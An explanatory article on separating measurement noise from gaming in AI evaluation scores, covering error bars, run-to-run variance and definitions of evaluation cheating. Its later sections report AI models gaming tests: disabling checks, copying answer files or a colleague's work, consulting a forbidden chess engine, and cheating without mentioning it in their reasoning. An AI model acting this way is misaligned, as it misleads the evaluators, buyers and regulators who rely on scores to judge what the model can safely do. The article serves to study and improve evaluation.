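# Separating measurement noise from gaming in AI evaluation scores

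## What a test score claims, and what else can move it

An AI evaluation is a test of how well an AI system does a certain kind of work. The evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, a program or a judge marks the results, and the marks add up to a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a new model, buyers use them to compare products, and governments consult them to judge whether a system could, for example, help with a cyberattack.

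All of these readers take the score as a sign of ability, but a score can change when the ability does not. Some of that change is noise, meaning variation that the system does not control and that does not reflect its ability, such as a lucky run or an overloaded server. Some of it is gaming, which means raising the score in a way that does not require the ability, such as reading the answers in a file that the evaluator forgot to delete. Repeating the test many times reduces the noise, but it does not correct a score inflated by gaming and can make that score look more reliable.

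### The parts of an evaluation

A benchmark is a shared collection of tasks, each of which is one problem with a defined input and a rule for success. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, takes its tasks from bug reports in popular Python projects. Software called the harness gives the system a bug report and tools, such as a command line for reading files and executing code. Each attempt at the problem is called a run and often takes many steps. The transcript records what the system wrote and did during the run. When the run ends, a grader gives the work a mark. On SWE-bench Verified, the grader is a program that executes the project's own tests, and the system passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Where no program can check the work, as with an essay, the grader is a person or a second AI model.

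The AI developer Anthropic describes the same parts in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, under slightly different names (a run is called a "trial"). It also distinguishes what a system reports from what it has done. For example, a booking assistant may say at the end of a run that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only that message will pass the run, although querying the database would show that the booking failed.

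The score reflects the model and its surrounding software together. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) treat the pair as the test-taker in tests of this kind, because how the software searches, uses tools and recovers from errors contributes substantially to the result. Here, "system" therefore means the AI model plus the tools and software it runs with.

A score also depends on how the evaluator combines results from repeated runs. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds at a task in 75% of its runs has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three runs is about 98%. An evaluator could publish any of these three figures to describe the same behaviour.

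### From a number to a claim

When an evaluator publishes a score of "62 out of 100", the hundred tasks usually stand in for the target ability, which is the broader ability the evaluator wants to measure. Official guidance calls this the "measurement construct". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to define it precisely before testing, partly because the definition limits what they may conclude afterwards.

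Claims based on test scores vary widely in scope. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) contrasts accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions, which evaluators can measure directly, with "mathematical reasoning", which they can measure only through proxies. A less obvious claim, about a system's accuracy on the larger population of questions similar to those in a benchmark, falls between these two. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes this from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. Two systems can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the larger population, because estimates for the population carry extra uncertainty from which questions happened to be included in the test.

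Truong and Koyejo treat the inference from score to ability as an argument. The data are that a model answered 47 of 60 questions correctly, and the claim is that it has a certain level of ability. The warrant connecting them is a justified belief that the test measures that ability and that the scoring correctly converts answers into an estimate of it. If the model had copied ten of its answers, the count of 47 would still be accurate, but the warrant would no longer hold.

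### Four components of a score

It helps to write the score of a single test as a sum:

**score = honest score + gaming gain + fixed test error + noise**

The *honest score* is the average score the system would get if every shortcut were closed. A shortcut is any route to a high score that does not need the target ability. The average must be for a test whose tasks and grader work as the evaluator intended, because faults in the test have their own term in the sum. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) defines a similar quantity for one kind of shortcut, contamination, where test questions are in a model's training data. Its "contamination-reduced ability" is the model's expected score on an idealised test that is as free of contamination as possible. No evaluator observes either quantity directly.

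The *gaming gain* is the average amount that shortcuts add to a score. It depends on a distortion, a systematic gap between what raises the score and what the evaluator wants to measure. The system may exploit this gap during a run, which is cheating in the sense used here, or the developer may exploit it, for instance by training on the test questions or choosing which scores to publish. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define evaluation cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the task was built, thereby undermining the measurement. Under this definition, cheating depends on what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

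*Noise* is whatever makes scores differ between runs without any change in ability. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, AI judges can grade the same answer differently, and servers time out. Noise averages to zero over many runs because any steady effect is classified separately. For example, a server that occasionally cuts a run short adds noise, but one that cuts off every long run lowers the score by the same amount each time, which is a steady effect.

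That steady loss is a *fixed test error*, the component that evaluators most easily misclassify. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, and a system knows the right answer to all five. It loses the same five points on every run, so averaging a thousand runs doesn't recover them. The error is therefore not noise. It is not gaming either, because the system exploited nothing, and closing every shortcut would not restore the points. A fixed test error can also raise a score, as when a grader passes any answer on a few tasks.

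Such errors can be very large. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where the key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks had a random element that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, the score was 95%. These faults don't account for the whole 53-point increase, because Anthropic had also switched to a less restrictive harness, which changed the system being tested.

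A benchmark's scores can include both a fixed error and a gain from gaming. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code. Overly strict tests lower a score and copied solutions raise it, so both may substantially affect a total that looks plausible.

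A fixed error in a test often affects some systems more than others, so it does not cancel out when their scores are compared. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that several of its tasks asked the system to reach a stated threshold, while the grader required it to go beyond that threshold. Anthropic reports that models that followed the instruction lost marks and models that ignored the stated goal did better.

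### Two questions about any change

When a score changes, an evaluator can first ask whether the system or its developer could have caused the change, and whether the ability the test is meant to measure changed.

| | Ability changed | Ability did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **System or developer could have caused it** | Real progress or decline: the developer trains a better programmer | Gaming: the developer trains on the test questions |
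| **Neither could have caused it** | Someone else altered the system: a hosting company serves a compressed version of the model | Noise, or a fixed test error that the evaluator introduced or repaired |

The first question is worded "could have" because an evaluator rarely knows the cause at first. The question helps rule out gaming in some cases. A developer doesn't control which of two servers crashes, so a crash gives no reason to suspect gaming, whereas a jump after a new round of training might be progress, gaming or some of each. The International Network warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A drop in score for this reason belongs in the lower left cell, which is easy to forget. The system being tested really is weaker, so the drop isn't due to bad luck or a flaw in the test.

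In the lower right cell, repetition distinguishes noise from a fixed error, because averaging shrinks only the noise. Repetition doesn't help in the top row, where a gain from gaming can be as stable as a real one.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and educational testers faced these problems long before AI evaluators did, and their two main terms apply here too. Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated on the same thing. Validity is how well it measures what it is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but inaccurate. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is useless, so validity requires some reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) treats random errors as a problem of reliability and systematic errors as a problem of validity.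 In the sum above, noise reduces reliability, while fixed errors and gains from gaming reduce validity.

The classical mathematics of testing shows why a high reliability figure offers no protection against gaming. It writes an observed score as X = T + E, where E is an error that averages zero and T is the "true score". Reliability is then the share of the variation between test-takers that comes from T:

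reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

"True" is a misleading word here, because T is only the average score a test-taker would get over endless repetitions. In the terms above, that average is honest score plus gaming gain plus fixed test error, so a steady gaming gain counts as signal in the formula. If some systems game a test and others do not, and their gains are unrelated to their ability, the gaming widens the spread of T and raises the reliability figure.

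Gaming can also make an individual system steadier. A pass-or-fail task that a system passes with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at one half and zero at certainty. A task that the system honestly solves half the time thus contributes as much run-to-run variation as a single task can. Once the system copies the answer, success is nearly certain and the variation all but disappears. (This assumes that the system finds the shortcut every time.)

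Truong and Koyejo illustrate the point with a benchmark made of 1,000 copies of one easy question, which would have extremely high internal consistency and almost no validity. On validity, they follow the Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it *cause* differences in the scores. Points from a shortcut don't meet the causal condition, even if they appear consistently.

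### Systems A and B

Suppose two systems take the same faultless test of 100 tasks. System A honestly solves 60% of the tasks. System B honestly solves 50% and gets another 12 points from an answer file the evaluator left exposed.

| | Honest score | Gaming gain | Fixed test error | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first run | 60 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 57 |
| A, second run | 60 | 0 | 0 | +4 | 64 |
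| B, every run | 50 | 12 | 0 | about 0 | about 62 |

A is ten points better than B at doing the work. B's other 12 points depend on a file that will not be there when a customer gives it a new problem. The numbers are invented, but the situation is realistic. The International Network lists solution files left in the test environment among the known loopholes. Contamination is a different shortcut, and *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) cites reported gains from it of a few points to twenty.

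Someone who sees only the scores will probably prefer B. With one run each, the winner depends on which of A's runs the evaluator got. With two runs each, B leads 62 to 60.5 and looks more dependable. But A's seven-point swing is ordinary. If A had an independent 60% chance of passing each task, its score would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, and a seven-point difference between two runs would be typical.

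Running the test more often would make the wrong ranking look more certain. A's average settles near 60 and B's stays near 62. After about 25 runs, the uncertainty in A's average is down to one point, half the gap, so by the usual statistical convention B is ahead. B does score higher on this test, but A is the more able model. NIST makes the general point that loopholes in effect penalise the models that keep closer to what the evaluator intended.

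If A had also used the file and gained the same 12 points, the averages would have been 72 and 62. Both numbers would have been wrong, though the ranking would still have been right. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* draws this distinction between uniform and differential contamination, and finds that reordering is rare. That is somewhat reassuring for people who only want to know which system is best, but it doesn't help anyone who needs an accurate score, for example to decide whether a system has crossed a danger threshold.

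Repeated scores let an evaluator estimate the size of the noise and the total of the other three components, but not how much each of the three contributes. B's 62 could be an honest 50 with 12 points of gaming, an honest 62 with none, or an honest 67 on a test with five broken answer keys. To choose between these explanations, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as a transcript in which B opens the answer file, or a second round of testing with the file deleted, in which B would fall to about 50 and A would stay near 60.

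## Noise: variation the system does not control

Noise enters a score wherever an equally competent evaluator could have made a different choice or had different luck. The evaluator selects some tasks from a larger set of suitable ones, and the model generates its words partly at random. The evaluator also chooses the wording of the prompt, the harness and, if the test needs one, the judge.

Some of these choices have the same effect in every run. A harsh judge marks harshly each time, so within one evaluation the harshness looks like a fixed error in the test. It becomes noise when the evaluator wants the claim to hold for any competent judge, because the judge used is then one of many who could have been chosen. The amount of noise in a score therefore depends on how broadly the claim is meant to apply, and published error bars often cover only part of that noise.

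### The standard error of a pass rate

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates. For a test of *n* independent tasks, each marked pass or fail, with a share *p* passed, it is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For System A, which passes 60% of 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.24/100), or 4.9 points. With 500 tasks, it is 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, and about 95 in 100 intervals built this way should contain the true value. System A's interval is roughly 50% to 70% with 100 tasks and 56% to 64% with 500. Using five times as many tasks only a little more than halves the interval's width, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks.

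The formula treats the tasks as independent random draws from a much larger pool, so it fails when they are related. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of MGSM, a maths test with the same 250 school problems in several languages, for 2,500 questions in total. A model that fails a problem in Spanish will probably fail it in German too, so the 2,500 questions provide less information than 2,500 independent ones would. On results from Anthropic models, allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

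The difference between two systems' scores contains the errors of both. If each score has an independent standard error of 2.2 points, the difference has a standard error of 2.2 × √2, or 3.1 points, so a two-point lead is very weak evidence that one system is better. An evaluator can reduce this error by giving both systems the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task. If the systems tend to fail the same tasks, an unlucky draw of hard tasks lowers both scores and largely cancels out of the difference.

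Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how much two models' scores must differ to pass the usual significance test on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points if the evaluator compares only their totals. Either comparing the models question by question or averaging many answers to each question lowers the threshold to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

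### Ten runs of the same system

Researchers who test coding agents, systems that work through a task in many steps with tools, usually run the agent once per task and publish the share it solved. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much that number depends on luck. They took three models, put each into two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran all twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. This gave them 60,000 transcripts. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At 0 the model should always take the likeliest one.)

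The best and worst scores from ten runs of the same combination, with nothing changed between runs, differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. If a paper reports a gain of two or three points from one run of each system, that gain may therefore be due to chance.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the standard deviation between runs in any of the six combinations, compared with the model's recommended temperature. At temperature 0, it ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and exceeded 1.5 in three combinations. Rounding errors in the model's arithmetic vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference is enough to change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

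In an agent's run, one changed word can alter everything that follows. For one model at its normal temperature, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token (a word or piece of a word), about 0.5% of the way through the transcript. At temperature 0, they diverged at the 56th. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs on a bug in Django, a Python web framework, that matched for the first 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place, and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place, and passed.

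Lowering the temperature can also change what the evaluator is measuring. DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended setting in one harness and 20.4% at temperature 0. The second figure describes a weaker system that nobody would deploy. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason and partly because it can increase other variance. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Temperature 0 rounds each chance to 0 or 1. The answers stop varying between runs, but the variance between questions triples, and rerunning cannot reduce it.

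The transcripts also allow a rough split between luck within tasks and luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. In the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, and the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that score. The standard deviation between runs was only 1.5 points. The formula includes both kinds of luck, but the ten runs used the same 500 tasks, so the variation between them reflects only luck within tasks. Because variances add, each kind accounts for about half of the total variance.

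In five attempts at each task, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% all five times. If it had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, those figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%. Some tasks are reliably easy for this model, some are reliably hard, and it solves the rest only on some attempts.

These systems had average scores from 16% to 64%. The score of a system that solves 90% of 500 tasks would vary less, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.3 points.

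### How many runs a two-point difference needs

An evaluator can calculate in advance how many runs a comparison requires. The calculation needs the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. It also needs two tolerances for error. By convention, the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist and wants an 80% chance, known as the power, of detecting one that does. The number of full runs for each system is then

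runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a difference of 2 points, the answer is 8.8, so each system needs nine runs. Bjarnason and colleagues give the following figures for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their data.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs to detect 1 point | Runs to detect 2 points | Runs to detect 5 points |
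|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 points | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| 1.8 points | 51 | 13 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many attempts. Nine runs of two systems on 500 tasks require 9,000 attempts, which is why academic groups in particular often run each system only once. Repeated runs are easier to justify for a claimed gain of two points than for one of ten, which a single run of each system can usually confirm.

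### This test or tests like it

Nine runs can establish that one system beats another by two points on those 500 tasks, but they provide much weaker evidence about how the two would compare on another 500. NIST calls accuracy on the tested tasks *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy on the wider set of similar tasks *generalized accuracy*, and the two need different error bars.

Wang illustrates the gap with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would always give the same scores, so an error bar based on reruns would have zero width. But if each model is right on a random half or so of all such questions, its score on any 100 of them has a standard deviation of about 5, so a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

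For the broader claim, Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B ) / δ²

σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of each system's result across repeated attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per task. More attempts shrink the σ²_A and σ²_B terms towards zero. The remaining term, ω², measures how much the gap between the two systems' chances of success varies from task to task. It is not divided by K, so only more tasks can reduce its effect.

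Miller's example assumes that each system's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks and that the two systems' chances have a correlation of 0.5. He sets ω² at 1/9 and finds that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 tasks, even with no variation between attempts. His assumptions actually give an ω² of 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. With the corrected value, detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,640 tasks, and a test of 500 tasks could reliably detect only differences of 3.6 points or more, however often the evaluator reran it.

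The choice of tasks adds less noise to comparisons between closely related systems, because their strengths and weaknesses nearly coincide. Wang compared two coding models trained from the same starting point and found that random task selection contributed only about a sixth as much standard error as randomness in the models' answers. Randomness in the answers was also typically the larger source across more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. Repeated attempts are therefore often worthwhile, although the returns diminish. Under Miller's assumption of evenly spread difficulty, making two attempts at each question instead of one cuts the variance of a single system's score by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

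NIST's *New Report* introduced the agency's guidance in February 2026. It shows that the simplest error bar, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √*n*, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST also used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to fit a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. This model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

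An evaluator can use the same statistical model to decide whether to add questions or repeat attempts. Language models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On the part about reading simple tables, they were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On the part about logical fallacies, the questions were closer in difficulty, but the models answered each one less consistently. An evaluator who wants a more precise score should therefore add questions to the tables part and repeat attempts on the fallacies part.

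Some claims are only about a fixed set of questions. Wang mentions a driving theory test with published questions, and famous open problems in mathematics, where the goal is to solve that particular problem. Few benchmarks are like this. Anyone who cites a coding score as evidence of coding ability is making a claim about tasks outside the test, so the error bar should include the uncertainty from sampling the tasks.

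### Dividing the variance among its sources

Tasks and random answers are two of several sources of variation. Psychologists developed generalizability theory to address the same problem with human examiners. The theory treats each condition of a test, such as the questions, the examiners and the occasion, as a separate source of variation and estimates how much each contributes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) adapts the theory to AI evaluation.

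The evaluator begins with a small pilot that combines everything with everything else: each task with each wording of the prompt and each judge, several times over. A statistical model then writes every mark as an overall average plus a series of adjustments. One adjustment is for the task, one for the prompt and one for the judge. Others are for pairs, since a judge may be strict only about certain tasks. What remains is unexplained variation and the difference between repeats. The model estimates a variance for each adjustment, and the evaluator divides each variance by the number of things the final test will average over:

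Var(score) = σ²(task)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M
+ σ²(task × prompt)/NV + σ²(task × judge)/NM + σ²(prompt × judge)/VM
+ σ²(unexplained)/NVM + σ²(repeat)/NVMR

N is the number of tasks, V the number of prompt wordings, M the number of judges and R the number of runs of each combination. (Messing's full version has two more terms, for temperature.) The standard error is the square root of the total. Because the pilot supplies the variances, the evaluator can calculate the standard error for different values of N, V, M and R before running the full test.

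The terms for the prompt, the judge and the pairing of the two are not divided by N, so adding tasks does not reduce them. As an invented example, suppose that the strictness of the competent judges an evaluator might have picked has a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the marks for individual tasks have a standard deviation of 48 points. The table ignores the other terms.

| Tasks | Standard error, counting tasks only | True standard error, one judge | "95%" intervals that contain the true value | True standard error, three judges |
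|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 90% | 5.1 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 75% | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 24% | 1.8 |

If an evaluator accounts only for variation between tasks, the confidence interval narrows as tasks are added, but it converges on the opinion of a single judge. With 10,000 tasks, the interval misses the average opinion of competent judges about three times in four. Adding two judges reduces the error more than increasing the number of tasks from 500 to 10,000 with one judge.

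Messing found this pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Three AI judges compared the answers in place of the voters, using five wordings of their instructions. The target was the average over all fifteen combinations of judge and wording. The usual 95% interval from a single combination contained the target about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. An interval from the full formula contained it at least 95% of the time, and more often in large samples, because it also allows for judges outside the panel.

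Averaging improved the verdicts as well as the error bars. When the judges rated answers on a five-point scale, the averaged ratings agreed with the human vote in 72.5% of matches, compared with 67.0% for a single judge. An average can still be wrong if the judges share a bias, such as a preference for answers from their own model family.

### Which source matters most

The largest source of noise differs from test to test. AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, checks whether a model gives unsafe answers in areas such as hate speech and self-harm. Messing, who contracts for MLCommons, had three AI judges each rate the same 141 answers from four models.

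The judge panel accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the final average. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular answers, and 12.4% from judges responding differently to the wording of their instructions. Differences between answers in the same hazard category added 20.8%, and the wording by itself added less than 0.5%. The judges rated 94% of the answers safe, and their disagreements were mostly about whether a refusal in the remaining 6% was good enough. No single judge was responsible, because the three judge-related shares still made up at least 68% of the variance when Messing removed any one judge.

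Those percentages are specific to this design, because a variance divided by 141 answers will look small beside one divided by three judges. An evaluator can still use them to decide where to spend more. Compared with the usual set-up of one judge and one wording, three judges and three wordings would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and repeating every judgement eight times would cost 120 times as much as the usual set-up and lower the standard error by only another 5%.

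MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance in its scores, and all effects involving prompt wording made up 2.7%. Asking each question three times in the same words, as some evaluators do to be safe, wasted two-thirds of the queries. It was better to add questions until none were left, and then to add wordings.

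For agents, the harness can affect scores as much as prompt wording does in other evaluations. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, and the error bars on its leaderboard reflect only the variation between reruns. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models in six harnesses and added two sources of variation that the error bars leave out. One is the sampling of tasks, which alone gives a standard error of 5.2 points at a 60% pass rate. The other arises because some models do better in one harness and some in another, and it has a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

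The published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard. With the additional sources included, the intervals overlap for all 16. Neighbours on a list of 17 models ranked by score tend to be close, and checking whether two intervals overlap is a less sensitive test than calculating an interval for the difference between the two scores. The ranking still has some value because models far apart on it may well differ, but a buyer has little reason to prefer the fifth model to the sixth.

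### Is prompt sensitivity noise?

A model that solves a problem under one wording but fails under another with the same meaning surely has a weakness, and calling the variation noise seems to excuse it. Messing cites an experiment in which formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points, which someone who depends on such a model would want to know.

The objection is right that the spread in scores across wordings is a property of the system. An evaluator can test many wordings and report the spread as a finding, just as the difference between solving a task once in five attempts and solving it every time is a finding about consistency. But a test with one wording doesn't measure the spread. It gives a single score that is too high or too low depending on which wording the evaluator happened to write, and the system had no influence on that choice. Averaging over wordings removes this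 luck without hiding the weakness, because a system that fails under half of them gets a lower average.

Differences in prompt wording are not always noise. A company that sells a chatbot with one fixed set of instructions can test it with those instructions, so it has no other wordings to average over. A new wording may also change the task. Messing counts wordings as interchangeable only if they keep the same task or marking scheme, content, answer format, level of reasoning and method of scoring. One of the five wordings in the MMLU experiment broke this rule by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter. The models wrote at length, and the system cut off many of their replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The size of this kind of noise therefore depends heavily on a judgement the evaluator makes before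 any calculation.

Similarly, the harness is part of the system when a company sells it and the model as one product, but it is a source of noise when someone wants to compare the models themselves, as readers of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard often do.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used generalizability theory to analyse more than 4,000 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in scores. The contributor, meaning roughly who submitted the model and how well they documented it, accounted for about 9%, and the model's architecture for 4%. Contributors differ in their training data and methods, so the variance they account for is noise to a researcher comparing architectures but relevant to one studying which training methods work.

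Developers face a similar choice during training, when scores vary from one saved copy of a model to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) treats this variation as noise, because a developer choosing between training recipes does not care at which step training paused. In that study, averaging scores over neighbouring copies made the evaluations consistently more reliable. Wang found that averaging over five copies made one coding model's doubtful lead over another clear.

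Noise matters most at the top of a ranking, which is the part people notice. Hardy and colleagues estimated a general ability for each model on the leaderboard, adjusting for size, contributor and type of training, and ranked the models again. The two rankings agreed well overall, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%. Some of the change arose because the original average rewarded skills specific to one benchmark, which general ability leaves out. Still, the models at the very top of a long list are disproportionately those that were lucky as well as able.

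Score differences caused by the choice of wording, harness or judge are noise only if whoever made the choice did not know which option would give the highest score. A developer who tries many variants and publishes only the best result is gaming the evaluation by using noise to raise the score.

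## Gaming: gains that bypass the ability being tested

The system itself can also game a test by cheating during a run. Published cheating rates range from 0.1% to 77.9%, largely because evaluators count different things.

### Three definitions of cheating

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) decides what counts as cheating by what the evaluator meant the task to measure. Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives the answer away, such as a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, it satisfies the grader without accomplishing the task. In CAISI's example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it disabled the check and passed.

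*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as a system taking an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, to reach a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. METR (2026) uses the word for improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows, rather than solving the task within the expected constraints.

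All three definitions cover a system that copies a forbidden answer key and passes. If the system tries to cheat and fails, AISI still counts the attempt. CAISI's definition requires a solved task and METR's requires an improved result, so neither strictly covers a failed attempt, although both organisations also track attempts.

They also diverge when the rules are badly written. CVE-Bench tests whether a system can exploit a known vulnerability in a piece of software, for example to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, flooded the server with random data until it went down, which requires no knowledge of the vulnerability. CAISI acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its instructions had not told systems to use the vulnerability. The instructions also banned looking up any additional information about it, although CAISI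 thought it reasonable to download the software's source code, as a human researcher would. A system could therefore cheat in CAISI's sense without breaking a rule, and downloading the code would break a rule without being cheating. AISI would probably have counted the download as cheating, because it applies that label to anything the rules explicitly prohibit.

### Whose intent decides

CAISI considers only the evaluator's intent because its definition is meant to protect a measurement. System B's 12 points from the answer file overstate its ability by the same amount whether B mistook the file for a permitted resource or knew it was off limits. NIST is concerned with external validity, meaning whether a result carries over to situations outside the test, and B's result does not carry over in either case.

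This approach is also more practical, because evidence of a system's intent is often missing and an evaluator who had to prove intent would leave many inflated scores uncorrected. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and AISI checked whether this reasoning mentioned the cheating. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave no sign of an unauthorised action in 40% of its cases. When AISI asked models about their behaviour afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules.

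Ignoring intent nevertheless discards information that people need when deciding whether to use a system. A system that misread the rules may behave well once they are clearer, but one that understood them and cheated anyway may also cheat at work, where checking is harder. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes the behaviour it found to knowing cheating, because the models showed awareness that users did not want the behaviour and disavowed cheating when asked.

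A more recent case comes from *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI systems take opportunities to cheat. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its skills. After a checker had rejected seven designs, the model searched for a colleague's submission. It wrote in its recorded reasoning that using someone else's work would misrepresent its abilities and that it should not look, but its next command printed the first 1,000 bytes of the colleague's file.

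Some apparent cheating may come from confusion about the task. Phan and colleagues repeated a chess test that asked systems to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms" and left a chess engine accessible to them. No language model can beat such algorithms through its own play. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine in 90% of 20 games and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. When the researchers changed one sentence to say that the test measured chess ability "with other players", the rates fell to 15% and 0%. Evaluators who define cheating only by what they intended would count every game in which a system consulted the engine, although some systems may have concluded that the engine was the only way to do what the prompt asked.

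CheatBench defines cheating as actions that violate what a person would normally expect in the situation, such as copying another candidate's work in a job interview. This standard falls between explicit rules and the system's private understanding. Phan and colleagues leave most of these expectations unstated because listing every prohibited action would make it a test of following instructions and hint that someone was checking.

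This standard is weak because a system may not share the researchers' view of what is obvious. Adding a sentence that told systems to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work cut GPT-6 Astra's overall CheatBench rate from 47.4% to 4.2%. Astra may have needed the clarification, or it may have already understood but taken only explicit requests seriously. The rates are consistent with both explanations. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder to excuse, because its rate was 74.9% without the sentence and 79.6% with it.

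### Exposed, used, credited

Intent does not determine whether a shortcut changed the score, since a system can open an answer file and still submit its own work. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, break the path from a loophole to a misleading score into three steps:

1. **Expose:** the test makes available some information or control that the task was meant to withhold, such as a hidden file or a grader the system can edit.
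2. **Exploit:** the system uses it to obtain or improve its score.
3. **Mislead:** the grader gives credit for the result, and the score overstates the target ability.

The task's specification shows what the system was supposed to have access to. The transcript and the submitted work show what it used, and the grader's record shows what earned credit. Where a suitable comparison exists, Shao and colleagues measure the effect as a gap:

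**G = S_exploit − S_intended**

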